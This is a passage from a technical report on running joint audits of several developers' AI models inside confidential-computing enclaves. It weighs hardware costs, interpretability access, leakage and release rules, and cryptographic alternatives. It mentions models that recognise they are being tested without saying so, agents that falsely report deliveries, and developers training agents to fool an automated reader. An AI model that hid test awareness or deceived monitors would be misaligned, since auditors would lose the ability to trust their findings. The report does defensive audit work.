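If company A withdraws on the sixth day and cancels the permission in its KMS, its enclave could keep running because it has already loaded the weights. A would have to rely on the host to shut the enclave down. To avoid this, the manifest could require each model's enclave to request permission from its developer every hour and to shut down if the developer refuses.

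After A leaves, the auditor can still use or complete 24 of the 60 mixed combinations, or 71,880 episodes. The departure does more harm to the plan that samples 12 combinations, because only three of those exclude A. Those three cover half of the remaining pairs of companies and roles. To cover the rest, the auditor would have to add the other three arrangements of B, C and D, which takes 8,985 episodes.

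A developer might also withdraw because it expects an embarrassing result. Keeping interim results secret makes such a withdrawal harder to time. The manifest should specify whether completed episodes still count after a withdrawal and whether the auditor can name the developer that withdrew. As Thijsman and colleagues point out, nobody can take back results after the system has released them.

Suppose company C releases a new version of its model during the audit. The new weights have a different hash, so the enclave should refuse to load them under the old manifest. All the parties would have to approve a new manifest and restart. Omega's differential attestation would shorten the checks, because only C's model has changed. At the rate Omega measured its 8-billion-weight model, measuring a model with 744 billion weights would take about 24 minutes.

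Repeating the episodes would take much longer. The 36 mixed combinations that include C's model need 107,820 episodes, which contain everything that model generates in the full test. On the hardware described next, the machine running it would therefore need about 13 days again. It would usually be simpler to finish the audit with the old version and test the new one in a separate session.

### Hardware for 179,700 episodes

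The full test has 179,700 episodes, the number needed to look for one-in-1,000 failures in all 60 mixed combinations. At 50,000 generated tokens per episode, the models would write almost nine billion tokens. With 30 messages per episode, that is about 1,700 tokens per message, most of it probably written reasoning that the other agents never see. If each developer's model has one machine with eight GPUs that writes 2,000 tokens per second, the test takes

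(179,700 × 50,000) ÷ (4 × 2,000) ≈ 1,123,000 seconds ≈ 13 days.

The total rises to about 17 days if the auditor also studies the models' internal signals and the work takes 33% longer, as it did in the faster of the runs reported by Tinfoil (2026), a confidential-computing company. The plan with 12 combinations would take 2.6 days, or 3.5 days with the same slowdown.

These totals assume that every machine stays busy. Each model writes a quarter of the text, so if D's model runs at half the speed of the others, its machine needs 26 days and the test cannot finish sooner.

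The assumed speed of 2,000 tokens per second is cautious for a model with 229 billion weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model of that size, on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs in confidential mode. It generated 2,449 tokens per second with 32 conversations at once and 5,717 with 128.

This estimate may be optimistic for larger models. Qwen3.5-397B generated 771 tokens per second when each prompt had about 4,000 tokens, but only 192 when each had about 32,000. At 771 tokens per second, the full test would take 34 days. Those tests used short answers and ran without some of the usual optimisations, so a well-tuned system should be faster.

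Asad and Grunseid also compared the same machine with its protection on and off, which gives a much firmer estimate of the slowdown than Nvidia's general figure of under 5%. With well-configured software, the protection reduced inference speed by about 1% to 3%. The loss reached 14% when answers were short, and 34% to 39% for a small model on unmodified serving software. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but their results are consistent with *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that reports a loss of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

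Memory determines how many machines each developer needs. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, a model with 744 billion weights takes up 744 GB. Eight GPUs with 141 GB each have

8 × 141 = 1,128 GB,

which leaves 384 GB for the conversations in progress and other working data. The nonprofit Pour Demain ran a model of this size, GLM-5.1, on eight such GPUs in confidential mode, according to Tinfoil. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would need 1,488 GB and would not fit. Two such models at 8 bits would not fit either, so a single enclave on one of these machines could not hold models of this size from even two developers.

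A model with more than about 1.1 trillion weights at 8 bits would have to run across several machines of this type. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly, but Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processors of both machines over a slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a model. They expect TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices to enclaves, to remove the need for the slower path, but the hardware and drivers they used do not yet support it.

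The restriction affects only a model that is spread over several machines. If four models each run on their own machine, they exchange only text, which the slower path can easily carry.

### Different chips and private software

These calculations assume that every developer can run its model on Nvidia GPUs, but companies use a range of hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that training large models combines GPUs with more specialised chips. Google, for example, designs its own processors, called TPUs, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. The software that runs a finished model is often written for a particular chip and kept private.

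A facility that accepted only Nvidia hardware would require some developers to convert their models. Google has shown this is possible for a small model by running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on an H100. But a converted model may not behave exactly like the one customers use. In a related case, Zhang and colleagues found that the same model gave detectably different answers from different providers. The auditor should therefore give the converted and ordinary versions the same harmless questions before the audit and compare their answers.

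Developers whose models already run on Nvidia GPUs would still have to adapt their software to confidential mode. Most of the 34% to 39% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured came from the way the serving software moved data between the processor and the GPU. They removed nearly all of it by changing that software. The host can't do this for a developer whose code is secret, so each developer would have to make the changes itself. Confidential mode also disables some tools that engineers use to time and debug GPU programs, because those tools could leak protected data.

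It is less clear which other accelerators a joint audit could use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls Nvidia's system the most mature enclave platform for AI. Of the six enclave platforms that Forough and colleagues compare, only Nvidia's H100 protects an accelerator's memory. The only accelerators that Phala lists for dstack are two generations of Nvidia GPUs. Neither list covers the whole market, so Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's GPUs may or may not now offer equivalent protection. Before approving one of these, the other parties should ask for an attestation that covers the chip's memory and its connection to the main processor.

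Even a valid attestation would offer less assurance if a developer designed its own chips. If Google ran Gemini on TPUs, its rivals would be relying on a signature that ultimately came from Google. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping Gemini and its weights on Google's own site and linking it to the other models' enclaves at an independent host. Google's rivals would then risk only the messages their models sent to Gemini. The auditor would be more exposed, because only Google's own hardware would protect its instructions for Gemini.

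## Looking inside the models and controlling what leaves the facility

Separate enclaves and a locked manifest can keep each company's weights in place while the models negotiate. But to learn why a negotiation went wrong, an auditor may also need to examine what happened inside the models, and every signal taken out of the facility carries some information about the models.

One reason to look inside a model is that it may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning this in its written reasoning (Apollo Research, 2026). Evaluators with white-box access can look for signs of this awareness and try to counter it by steering, which means changing the model's activations while it runs.

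### What a model reveals besides its weights

The most obvious leak is transcripts, which a rival can train on. The models' written reasoning is more useful to a rival than their messages, because it includes the steps that led to each decision.

Token probabilities can give away part of the model itself. In its last step, a language model typically multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a table of weights, U, to get a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

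z = Uh

In a model with d = 6,000 and V = 150,000, each list of scores has 150,000 entries but is a mixture of the same 6,000 patterns, the columns of U. An auditor with slightly more than 6,000 varied, complete lists could therefore calculate d, which is part of the architecture, and recover U up to a change of coordinates. Complete lists of log-probabilities work almost as well as the scores. Releasing only the 20 most likely tokens makes this much harder.

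Activations reveal the number and width of a model's layers, and a rival could use them to train an imitation that copies the model's intermediate steps as well as its answers. If the same model had 80 layers and used two bytes per number, it would produce 0.96 MB of activations per token, or 48 GB for an episode of 50,000 tokens. Even if nobody objected to their release, the auditor would have to analyse them inside the facility because of their size.

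Timing reveals less, but it is easy to overlook. If company A's model usually answers in two seconds and sometimes takes 40, B's program can estimate how much hidden reasoning A's model did. The relay can prevent this by delivering messages on a fixed schedule. At one message a minute, an episode of 30 messages would take half an hour instead of about 13 minutes, although the machines could work on other episodes between messages.

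Error messages are hard to handle because a developer needs them to fix its own model, but they can contain confidential information. A crash report might show both the dimensions of a layer, which the developer wants to hide from everyone else, and the message the model was reading, which came from a rival. Even the size of a model's weights or serving code can be highly sensitive, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). The facility could release a short error code instead and let the developer reproduce the fault with invented prompts.

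### The glass-box proposal

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "glass-box" architecture, in which evaluators can study a model's internal computations but can't take its weights. They would use this access to look for things that black-box tests can't reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed.

The model runs on confidential-computing hardware. An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives the evaluator analytical signals without revealing the weights, and an egress pipeline limits how much information anyone can extract through the results. In the purchasing test, such a pipeline might accept results only in an agreed format, round the numbers, count their size against a daily limit and hold any text for a reviewer.

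A white paper by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain describes a similar system. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four kinds of limited white-box access that it allows:

- Activation capture records the model's internal numbers, for example so that a detector can look for signs of deliberate coordination.
- Representation steering changes those numbers during a run. The auditor could compare negotiations with and without the change.
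- Expert-routing analysis shows which of a model's specialised parts, called experts, handle each token. The open-weight model GLM-5.1 has 256 experts and chooses eight at a time, according to Vultr's *GLM 5.1*.
- Input gradients show which words in a message had the most influence on the model's reply.

The glass-box paper also contains a formal threat model, an analysis of the remaining risks and three deployment layouts. The layouts divide trust among the parties in different ways, so a developer that rejects one might accept another.

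The proposal deals with outside evaluators who want access to a developer's model. A joint audit would need a broader threat model that treats each developer as a possible attacker of the others.

The paper calls the underlying confidential computing production-ready, but says the instrumentation layer is a design that still has to be implemented and tested. It recommends starting with a pilot facility of limited scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that the secure auditing infrastructure implemented so far falls short of what is possible.

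The claim about the hardware is convincing for a model that fits on one machine, but less convincing for a larger one, because Nvidia's confidential mode forces data moving between machines onto a slower path.

### The GLM-5.1 test

Pour Demain tried part of this when it ran GLM-5.1 on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in confidential mode, using Tinfoil's platform. It read the activations with vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI, and demonstrated the access controls from its white paper.

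Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in normal serving and by 33.4% with vLLM-Lens attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give times for three set-ups, apparently with a different model:

| Set-up | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown | GLM-5.1 slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| CUDA Graphs off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
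| CUDA Graphs off, vLLM-Lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

A GPU takes its instructions from the main processor, and one token requires hundreds of them. CUDA Graphs records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. The tool inserts small pieces of Python code between the model's layers. A replayed recording skips that code, so the auditor has to turn CUDA Graphs off and send every instruction separately.

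Confidential mode slows each of those instructions because communication between the processor and the GPU has to pass through an encrypted staging area. Turning off CUDA Graphs without attaching the tool raised the slowdown from 11.1% to 33.1%, about four-fifths of the total increase. The tool added the remaining five percentage points.

The 33.4% figure understates how much looking inside the model slows the work, because it compares the slow way of running the model with and without protection. In the table, switching from normal protected serving to protected serving with the tool makes the work take 4.4 times as long. The full purchasing test would therefore go from 13 days to 57, rather than to the roughly 17 days estimated by adding a third. The slowdown would probably be smaller on a busy machine, where each instruction serves many conversations at once.

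The auditor can avoid most of this overhead by running the test normally and studying selected episodes afterwards. A model writes one token at a time but can read a finished text in one parallel pass, so it needs far fewer instructions to reread an episode than to generate it. The log would have to include the model's exact reasoning as well as its messages. Steering still requires a live run because it changes what the model writes.

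Pour Demain made the measurements, but this account comes from Tinfoil, which sells the platform. Two weeks later, Tinfoil published a much wider range of results from its own tests in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). Slowdowns were about 1% with software adapted to confidential mode, but with standard software they were about 30% on busy machines and over 100% on lightly loaded ones. This fits the differences that Asad and Grunseid found between adapted and unmodified software. The 6.7% figure is therefore believable for Pour Demain's set-up, but an auditor shouldn't assume it applies to another.

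Newer GPUs may make the problem worse. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode increased the time to issue one instruction on Nvidia's Blackwell generation from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, a factor of 3.5. That time roughly doubled on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If a token needs 1,000 instructions, confidential mode adds almost 0.02 seconds per token on Blackwell.

The test covered only some of the methods in Pour Demain's white paper. *vLLM-Lens* says the tool works only on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Auditors would need other tools to examine expert routing and input gradients. The test shows that the method works technically, but because GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, it doesn't show that a developer would allow the method on a secret model.

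### How long it would take to copy the weights

A limit on how much data can leave the facility each day gives some protection even if someone plants malicious code inside. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.1 takes up 744 GB. Copying it out would take

744,000 MB ÷ 10 MB per day = 74,400 days, or about 204 years

744 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 744 days, or about two years.

At the lower limit of 10 MB a day, copying the whole model would take 204 years, so stealing all of it is impractical. The higher limit gives much less protection, especially because a thief could first compress the weights to half a byte each and finish in about a year. The limit has to apply to the total data leaving the facility, including error reports, across all recipients. If four parties could each take out 10 MB a day, they could pool their shares and have the whole model in 51 years.

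This calculation applies only to copying the full set of weights, and many secrets are much smaller. A description of the architecture might fit on a page. The table U in the earlier example has 900 million weights, and 6,000 complete lists of scores at two bytes per entry take up 1.8 GB. Copying those lists out would take less than two days at a limit of 1 GB a day, or six months at 10 MB a day.

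Someone can imitate a model without its weights by training another model on its answers. A limit of 10 MB a day lets out 200 MB in 20 days, enough for 100,000 answers of 2,000 characters each. Google reported a distillation attack on Gemini that used the same number of queries. Stealing the weights under this limit would take two centuries, but a distillation attack of that size would be possible within one audit.

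Answers to varied and difficult questions would be far more valuable as training data than messages about deliveries, so developers have a reason to restrict what the auditor can ask. In the 2026 trials, according to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could see neither the evaluators' prompts nor Gemini's responses. A dishonest evaluator could have collected training data without the developer noticing.

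### Choosing a release rule

The parties can also restrict the kind of information that leaves. The strictest rules make it hard to investigate a failure that nobody expected.

Suppose the auditor runs 2,995 episodes with A's model as buyer, B's as seller and D's as haulier. In 40 of them, the agents report that the goods have arrived, but the simulated tool records show that nobody shipped them. The auditor planned to measure prices, losses and broken-off negotiations, and all of these look normal. Four release rules would give the auditor very different chances of discovering the problem.

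| Release rule | What leaves | Size in this example | Main cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate scores only | Totals and averages for agreed measures | Under 1 kB | It finds only what it planned to measure |
| Reviewed excerpts | Passages that a reviewer has cleared | 43 MB for 215 full episodes | Review is slow and may remove evidence |
| Differential privacy | Scores with random noise added | Under 1 kB | The noise hides rare failures |
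| Open model as reader | Answers to fixed questions | About 375 bytes per yes/no question | It depends on the reader's judgement |

The design by Trask and colleagues sends the evaluator aggregate scores, although AVERI received full answers in practice. With only aggregate scores, the auditor in this example would probably miss the false delivery reports. If the relay keeps its encrypted log, the auditor can add a measure later and apply it to the stored episodes without running the models again. But the auditor would need a reason to suspect a problem before it knew which measure to add.

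Excerpts let a person notice something unexpected. An auditor choosing episodes at random would need about 215 for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 40. At four bytes per token, the full text of all 215 would be 43 MB, more than four days' allowance at 10 MB a day.

Reviewing transcripts is difficult in a joint audit. Developer A's staff should check what A's model wrote, but the model's reasoning may quote developer B's offers. A might also remove an embarrassing passage by claiming it is a trade secret. The rules should therefore list the permitted reasons for removing text and let a neutral reviewer settle disputes.

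Differential privacy adds enough random noise to a result to hide the influence of any single record. If L and L′ are two logs that differ in one episode, the noisy calculation M must satisfy

P(M(L) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(L′) ∈ S)

for every set of possible results S. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a simple count, the usual method (called Laplace noise) keeps the published number within 3/ε of the true one 95% of the time. With ε = 1, the 40 failures would appear as a number between 37 and 43. With ε = 0.1, the range would be 10 to 70. A failure that occurred only three times would be hard to distinguish from zero even at ε = 1. Each further question also uses up privacy, so ten questions at ε = 0.1 add up to a total of 1.

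A bigger problem is that this method protects individual episodes, while a developer mostly wants to hide facts about its model, which influence every episode. To hide the whole contribution of B's model, the calculation would have to allow for changes in all 2,995 episodes. At ε = 1, the noise would then be about ±9,000, three times the number of episodes. Differential privacy suits audits that use personal records, but it can't both conceal how a model behaves and report that behaviour accurately.

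Under the fourth rule, a model replaces the human reader. Proponents call this an "auditor in a box". The parties choose an open-weight model that everyone can inspect and run it inside an enclave. It reads the full transcripts and answers only questions that all the parties have signed. A simple program then blocks any output except, say, yes or no.

This rule gives the auditor a good chance of finding the false reports, because the list can include broad questions such as "Did an agent report anything inconsistent with the tool records?" The auditor could then ask which agent made the report first and whether another agent had misled it. Twenty yes/no answers about each of the 40 episodes would take only 100 bytes.

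The reader will make mistakes, which matter most when the failure is rare. If it wrongly flagged 1% of normal episodes, it would add about 30 false alarms to the 40 real cases. With only three real cases, about 30 of the 33 flags would be wrong. The error rate may be higher than 1%, given how often the AI judges in the safety institutes' third joint exercise disagreed with human reviewers.

An open reader is also easier to deceive, because a developer can download it, practise on it, and train its own agent to write messages that make the reader overlook a problem. To make this harder, the parties could approve several readers and choose one at random after the episodes are complete. A developer that disputes a flag could have the enclave ask the reader a second question about the same transcript. The log should record failed appeals, because a developer could otherwise keep rewording the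 question until an answer cleared its model.

For a first joint audit, the parties should probably combine two of these rules. The open model would search all the episodes, and human reviewers would then approve excerpts from a few of the flagged ones for release. Ten full episodes, about 2 MB, would usually be enough for a person to judge whether the failure was real, but would give a rival little to train on.

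### Keeping the test code secret

The release rules also affect how much of their code auditors can keep secret. Auditors want secrecy so that developers can't train models to evade their detectors, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that when evaluators lack privacy, their independence and results are hard to trust. But developers want to inspect any code that runs next to their weights, in case it leaks the weights through the results.

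According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could read the institute's test code and refuse any computation in the 2024 trial. In an investigation, a developer with these powers could block a line of inquiry as soon as the code revealed what the auditor suspected. In a joint audit with four developers, each could have such a veto.

An instrumentation interface could reduce the conflict by separating code from its settings. The developers would inspect and approve general-purpose code once, such as a program that applies a detector to a chosen layer. The detector's numbers and the choice of layer would count as data, which the auditor could keep secret and change without further approval.

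Detectors with secret settings can still leak information. A simple detector calculates a weighted sum of a layer's activations. If the auditor sets one weight to 1 and the rest to 0, the detector returns a single activation, so 6,000 such detectors would reveal a whole layer of 6,000 activations. The interface should therefore return only yes or no and limit the number of detectors. With 100 detectors each giving one answer per episode, 2,995 episodes produce at most 37 kB, whatever the detectors' settings.

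That is far too little to hold a useful copy of the weights, but enough to describe the architecture. So a developer might want an independent specialist to read the auditor's program, under a confidentiality agreement, when it uses a new method that the approved code doesn't cover.

Linked enclaves reduce how much code needs this kind of review. Code that scores only messages and tool records can run in the relay's enclave, which contains no weights. Code that reads activations has to run next to a model, but only that model's developer needs to approve it, so A's engineers would never have to see the code that examines B's model.

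The developers will also want to know that the auditor judged them all by the same rules. The auditor can put a hash of its secret scoring code in the manifest before the test. If a developer later disputes the findings, an arbiter can compare the code with the hash and check how it scored each model. Because the developers don't see the code, the auditor could reuse it in its next audit with less risk.

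## Cryptographic methods that do not rely on trusted hardware

Every arrangement that uses enclaves depends on chips that work as their makers describe. Cryptography could remove that dependence. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption keep data secret during computation, and zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove which model produced an answer. Researchers have applied all three to language models, but none can yet handle long negotiations between leading models.

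### Multi-party computation

Suppose company A has the secret number 7, company B has the secret number 5, and they want to know the product. They calculate modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Each company splits its number into two shares. A picks 60 at random, keeps it as one share and sends B the other, 48, because 60 + 48 = 108 leaves a remainder of 7. B splits 5 in the same way.

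To add their numbers, the companies would each only need to add the shares they hold. To multiply them, the companies also need a triple, which is three numbers a, b and c with c = a × b. Here the triple is (3, 4, 12). Each company holds shares of the triple, but neither knows the numbers themselves. An outside dealer can prepare triples, or the companies can prepare them together with a slower protocol.

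| Number | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| A's secret, 7 | 60 | 48 |
| B's secret, 5 | 20 | 86 |
| a = 3 | 50 | 54 |
| b = 4 | 90 | 15 |
| c = 12 | 33 | 80 |
| Product, 35 | 43 | 93 |

The companies calculate the last row as follows:

1. Each subtracts its share of a from its share of 7. A gets 10 and B gets −6. They exchange these results and add them, which gives 4 (7 − 3).
2. They do the same with 5 and b. A gets −70 and B gets 71, which gives 1 (5 − 4).
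3. Since 7 = a + 4 and 5 = b + 1, the product is (a + 4)(b + 1) = c + 4b + a + 4. Each company works this out with its own shares, and only A adds the final 4. A gets 33 + 360 + 50 + 4 = 447, which leaves 43. B gets 80 + 60 + 54 = 194, which leaves 93.
4. Together, 43 + 93 = 136, which leaves 35. With the whole numbers in place of the shares, the sum is 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.

B has seen two numbers that involve A's secret: the share 48 and the difference 4. Because A chose 60 at random, 48 is equally likely whatever the secret is. The difference could equally come from 7 and a mask of 3, from 50 and a mask of 46, or from any of 99 other pairs. A knows just as little about B's 5. The companies must use each triple only once, because using the same mask for two secrets would reveal the difference between them.

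If the companies combine their shares, 43 and 93, they recover the product, 35, and A can divide it by its own number, 7, to find B's number. In a longer calculation, they therefore leave each intermediate result in shares and reveal only the final answer.

This version assumes that both companies follow the protocol. If B added 1 to its last share, the result would be 36 and A couldn't tell. Stronger versions attach a check value to every share, which takes more computation.

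### Why language models are expensive to run this way

A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token. If each multiplication used its own triple and each number took 8 bytes, the two companies would exchange 256 GB per token. Practical systems instead use one large triple for a whole table of weights. The companies can reveal the masked weights once and then exchange only masked inputs, which are much smaller.

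Non-linear functions don't allow this shortcut. Softmax, for example, turns a model's scores into probabilities using exponentials and division, while shares directly support only addition and multiplication. Even a comparison is difficult, because neither A's share of 60 nor B's share of 48 reveals whether the secret is above 50. The companies have to work through the binary digits of their shares, often over many rounds of messages. Communication accounts for a large part of MPC's overhead, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026).

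*FuseFSS* (2026) reduces the messages by giving two servers large prepared keys for these functions. The servers took 3.0 seconds to process a 128-token text with BERT-large, 26% less than with the earlier system Sigma. An ordinary GPU would typically need milliseconds. The servers exchanged 2.4 GB of data and used up 37 GB of keys, although BERT-large has only about 340 million weights and does not generate text.

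### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer do the whole calculation on data it can't read. This requires heavy computation, whereas secure multi-party computation (MPC) requires less computation but more messages between computers, according to *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023).

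A simplified version of an early scheme shows how a server can compute on encrypted data. The auditor's secret key is 101. The auditor encrypts each bit by adding a random multiple of 101 to a small number, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. Two encrypted 1s might be 7 + 707 = 714 and 5 + 404 = 409. A server that doesn't know the key multiplies them and returns 292,026. The auditor divides by 101 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the answer is 1.

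The small numbers are called noise, and they grow with every multiplication. If the server multiplied by 409 again, the noise would be 35 × 5 = 175. Because this exceeds 101, the remainder would be 74, which is even, and the auditor would read the answer as 0 instead of 1. To prevent this, the server has to refresh the encrypted data from time to time, a slow step called bootstrapping.

Real schemes use far larger numbers and encrypt many values together. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for running models such as Llama-3-8B on encrypted data, can fit 32,768 values in each ciphertext (encrypted block).

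The non-linear functions are again a major cost. The server has to replace them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*, give a degree d that is high enough:

d ≥ h(C/τ)^(1/s)

Here h is half the width of the range of inputs, τ is the largest acceptable error, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the range doubles this degree. Language models produce a few extreme values, which widen the range and slow the calculation for all the others. Fan and colleagues transform the weights beforehand to spread out these extremes. Their system processed a 128-token input in 366 seconds on one H100, 4.5 times as fast as an earlier method on the same hardware.

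The fastest system so far is probably Bel-0, which Belfort released on November 30, 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and generates about two tokens per second (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*), or more exactly 1.7, according to Belfort's *Current limitations*. The public preview uses one secret key for all users, so it doesn't yet protect anyone's data, though testers have also run it with their own keys.

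Homomorphic encryption would suit a joint audit in which each model stays on its developer's servers. The auditor would encrypt the instructions, and the relay would pass encrypted messages between the models. Company A couldn't read the test questions or B's messages, so it couldn't train on them.

However, A could secretly run a different model. Belfort acknowledges that a server could do this and return a valid encrypted answer. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol. A would still see the time and size of each request, and the auditor could read every message because it holds the key.

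### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model without revealing it. If the developer later swaps the model, the new one won't match the commitment.

A small example uses remainders after division by 23. Company A has the secret number 7 and publishes the remainder of 2⁷, which is 13, as its commitment. It then proves to B that it knows the secret:

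1. A picks 5 at random and sends B the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9.
2. B picks the challenge 3 at random.
3. A calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 4. (The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so 2²⁶ and 2⁴ have the same remainder.)
4. B checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ have the same remainder. Both leave 16.

Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. B learns nothing new from the exchange, because it could have chosen 3 and 4 itself and worked backwards to the 9. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing the challenge, or working out the secret from the commitment, is practically impossible.

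Proofs for language models use different mathematics but also combine a commitment with random challenges. The prover calculates each challenge from a hash of the proof so far, so it can produce the proof on its own. It turns the model's calculation into polynomials, which the verifier checks at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if there are p points to choose from, a false claim passes one check with a probability of at most d/p. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁴ points, that is less than one in 10³¹.

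Non-linear functions are also slow to prove. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves steps of training, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for four models with between one and two billion weights.

A successful proof shows that the committed model produced a given reply to a given prompt. If the developer uses the same commitment for its customers, the customers can check that they are getting the audited model. But the proof doesn't show that the model is safe, and it doesn't hide the prompt from the developer, which has to run the model on it.

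### The best results for proofs

Proofs now require much less computation than they used to. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an earlier system, zkPyTorch, that took 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (December 2025) said that turning a model into a provable form often multiplied the computation required by 1,000 to 10,000, and judged such proofs infeasible for interactive use.

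The strongest zero-knowledge result is FlashProve, from Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It generates proofs for replies from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them per token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. This is 72 to 94 times slower per GPU than ordinary serving. The developer needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and this commitment covers about 16 million requests.

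The figure of 110 tokens per second includes all the text the prover processes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that, by default, each proof covers up to 1,024 tokens of text but checks only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the computation of a whole reply, including the sampling. With Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU, it took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens. However, its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Even the sampled purchasing test, with 12 combinations, uses each developer's model in 26,955 episodes, so one proof per episode would exceed that estimate.

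Both systems prove the computations of an integer version of the model, because ordinary models use rounded decimals, whose exact results can vary between runs. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two standard benchmarks, its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals, so most of the differences may be harmless. But one different token can change the rest of a negotiation. A developer using these proofs would have to run the integer version in the audit and sell that same version.

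*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. The ordinary model runs unchanged and records its intermediate values, and the developer then proves that randomly chosen steps were correct within rounding error. The guarantee is weaker because, with the default settings, a developer could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% would take 6.6 times as many samples. So far, the largest end-to-end tests have used small models, including one with 0.6 billion weights that took 450 seconds to prove.

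| System | Method | Model | Hardware | Time | Data sent or prepared | Assumes parties follow the protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FuseFSS* | MPC, two servers | BERT-large, 0.34 billion weights | 2 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 3.0 s per 128-token text | 2.4 GB, plus 37 GB of keys | Usual for this design |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366 s per 128-token input | – | Yes |
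| Belfort | Homomorphic encryption | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 B200s | 0.6 s per token | 1.4 MB per 100-token answer, plus 45 GB of keys once | Yes, for a correct answer |
| Anthropic | Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1 H100 | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB per proof | No |
| Solberg | Proof without zero knowledge | Qwen2.5-32B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s per 4,096 tokens | 141 MB per proof | No |

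### How far this is from a joint audit

At 50,000 tokens per episode, the full purchasing test would use almost nine billion tokens. *FuseFSS* exchanged about 19 MB per token when running a model about 2,000 times smaller than one with 744 billion weights. At that rate, one episode would require exchanging 930 GB, and the whole test 167 million GB.

Bel-0, Belfort Labs' prototype encrypted chatbot, is about 70 times slower than an ordinary model and costs more than 600 times as much to run, according to Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. Running Bel-0 on one machine with eight GPUs, the auditor would need eight hours per episode and about 168 years for the full test. Finishing in 20 days would take around 3,060 of these machines. Belfort estimates that sharing a GPU among several users could lower the price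 to a dollar per 2,800 tokens, but the test would still cost $3.2 million. The present version also couldn't run the test, because it accepts only 513 tokens per request and messages in the test average about 1,700.

Among these methods, zero-knowledge proofs come closest to being practical. At FlashProve's speed, 48 H100s could process nine billion tokens in 20 days. But FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is too short for a single average message, let alone the conversation before it.

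Proofs for agents also have to cover more than the model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier systems prove only a single use of the model, so a dishonest provider could still invent the results of tool calls. This is less of a problem in a joint audit, because the auditor's relay supplies the tools.

### What changes with more than two parties

Suppose the four developers and the auditor run an MPC. If they split each number into five shares that add up to it, and each party holds one share, any four parties can collude and still learn nothing about the number from their shares. But the calculation stops if any party drops out.

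Shamir's secret sharing, a standard alternative, uses a polynomial curve of degree t. The number is the curve's starting point, and each party receives a different point on the curve. Any t + 1 points determine the curve, but t points reveal nothing about the number. Among n parties, the number therefore stays secret even if t of them collude, and the calculation can finish even if n − t − 1 drop out, provided that the remaining parties follow the protocol and the triples are ready.

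| Degree t | Colluders tolerated | Dropouts tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
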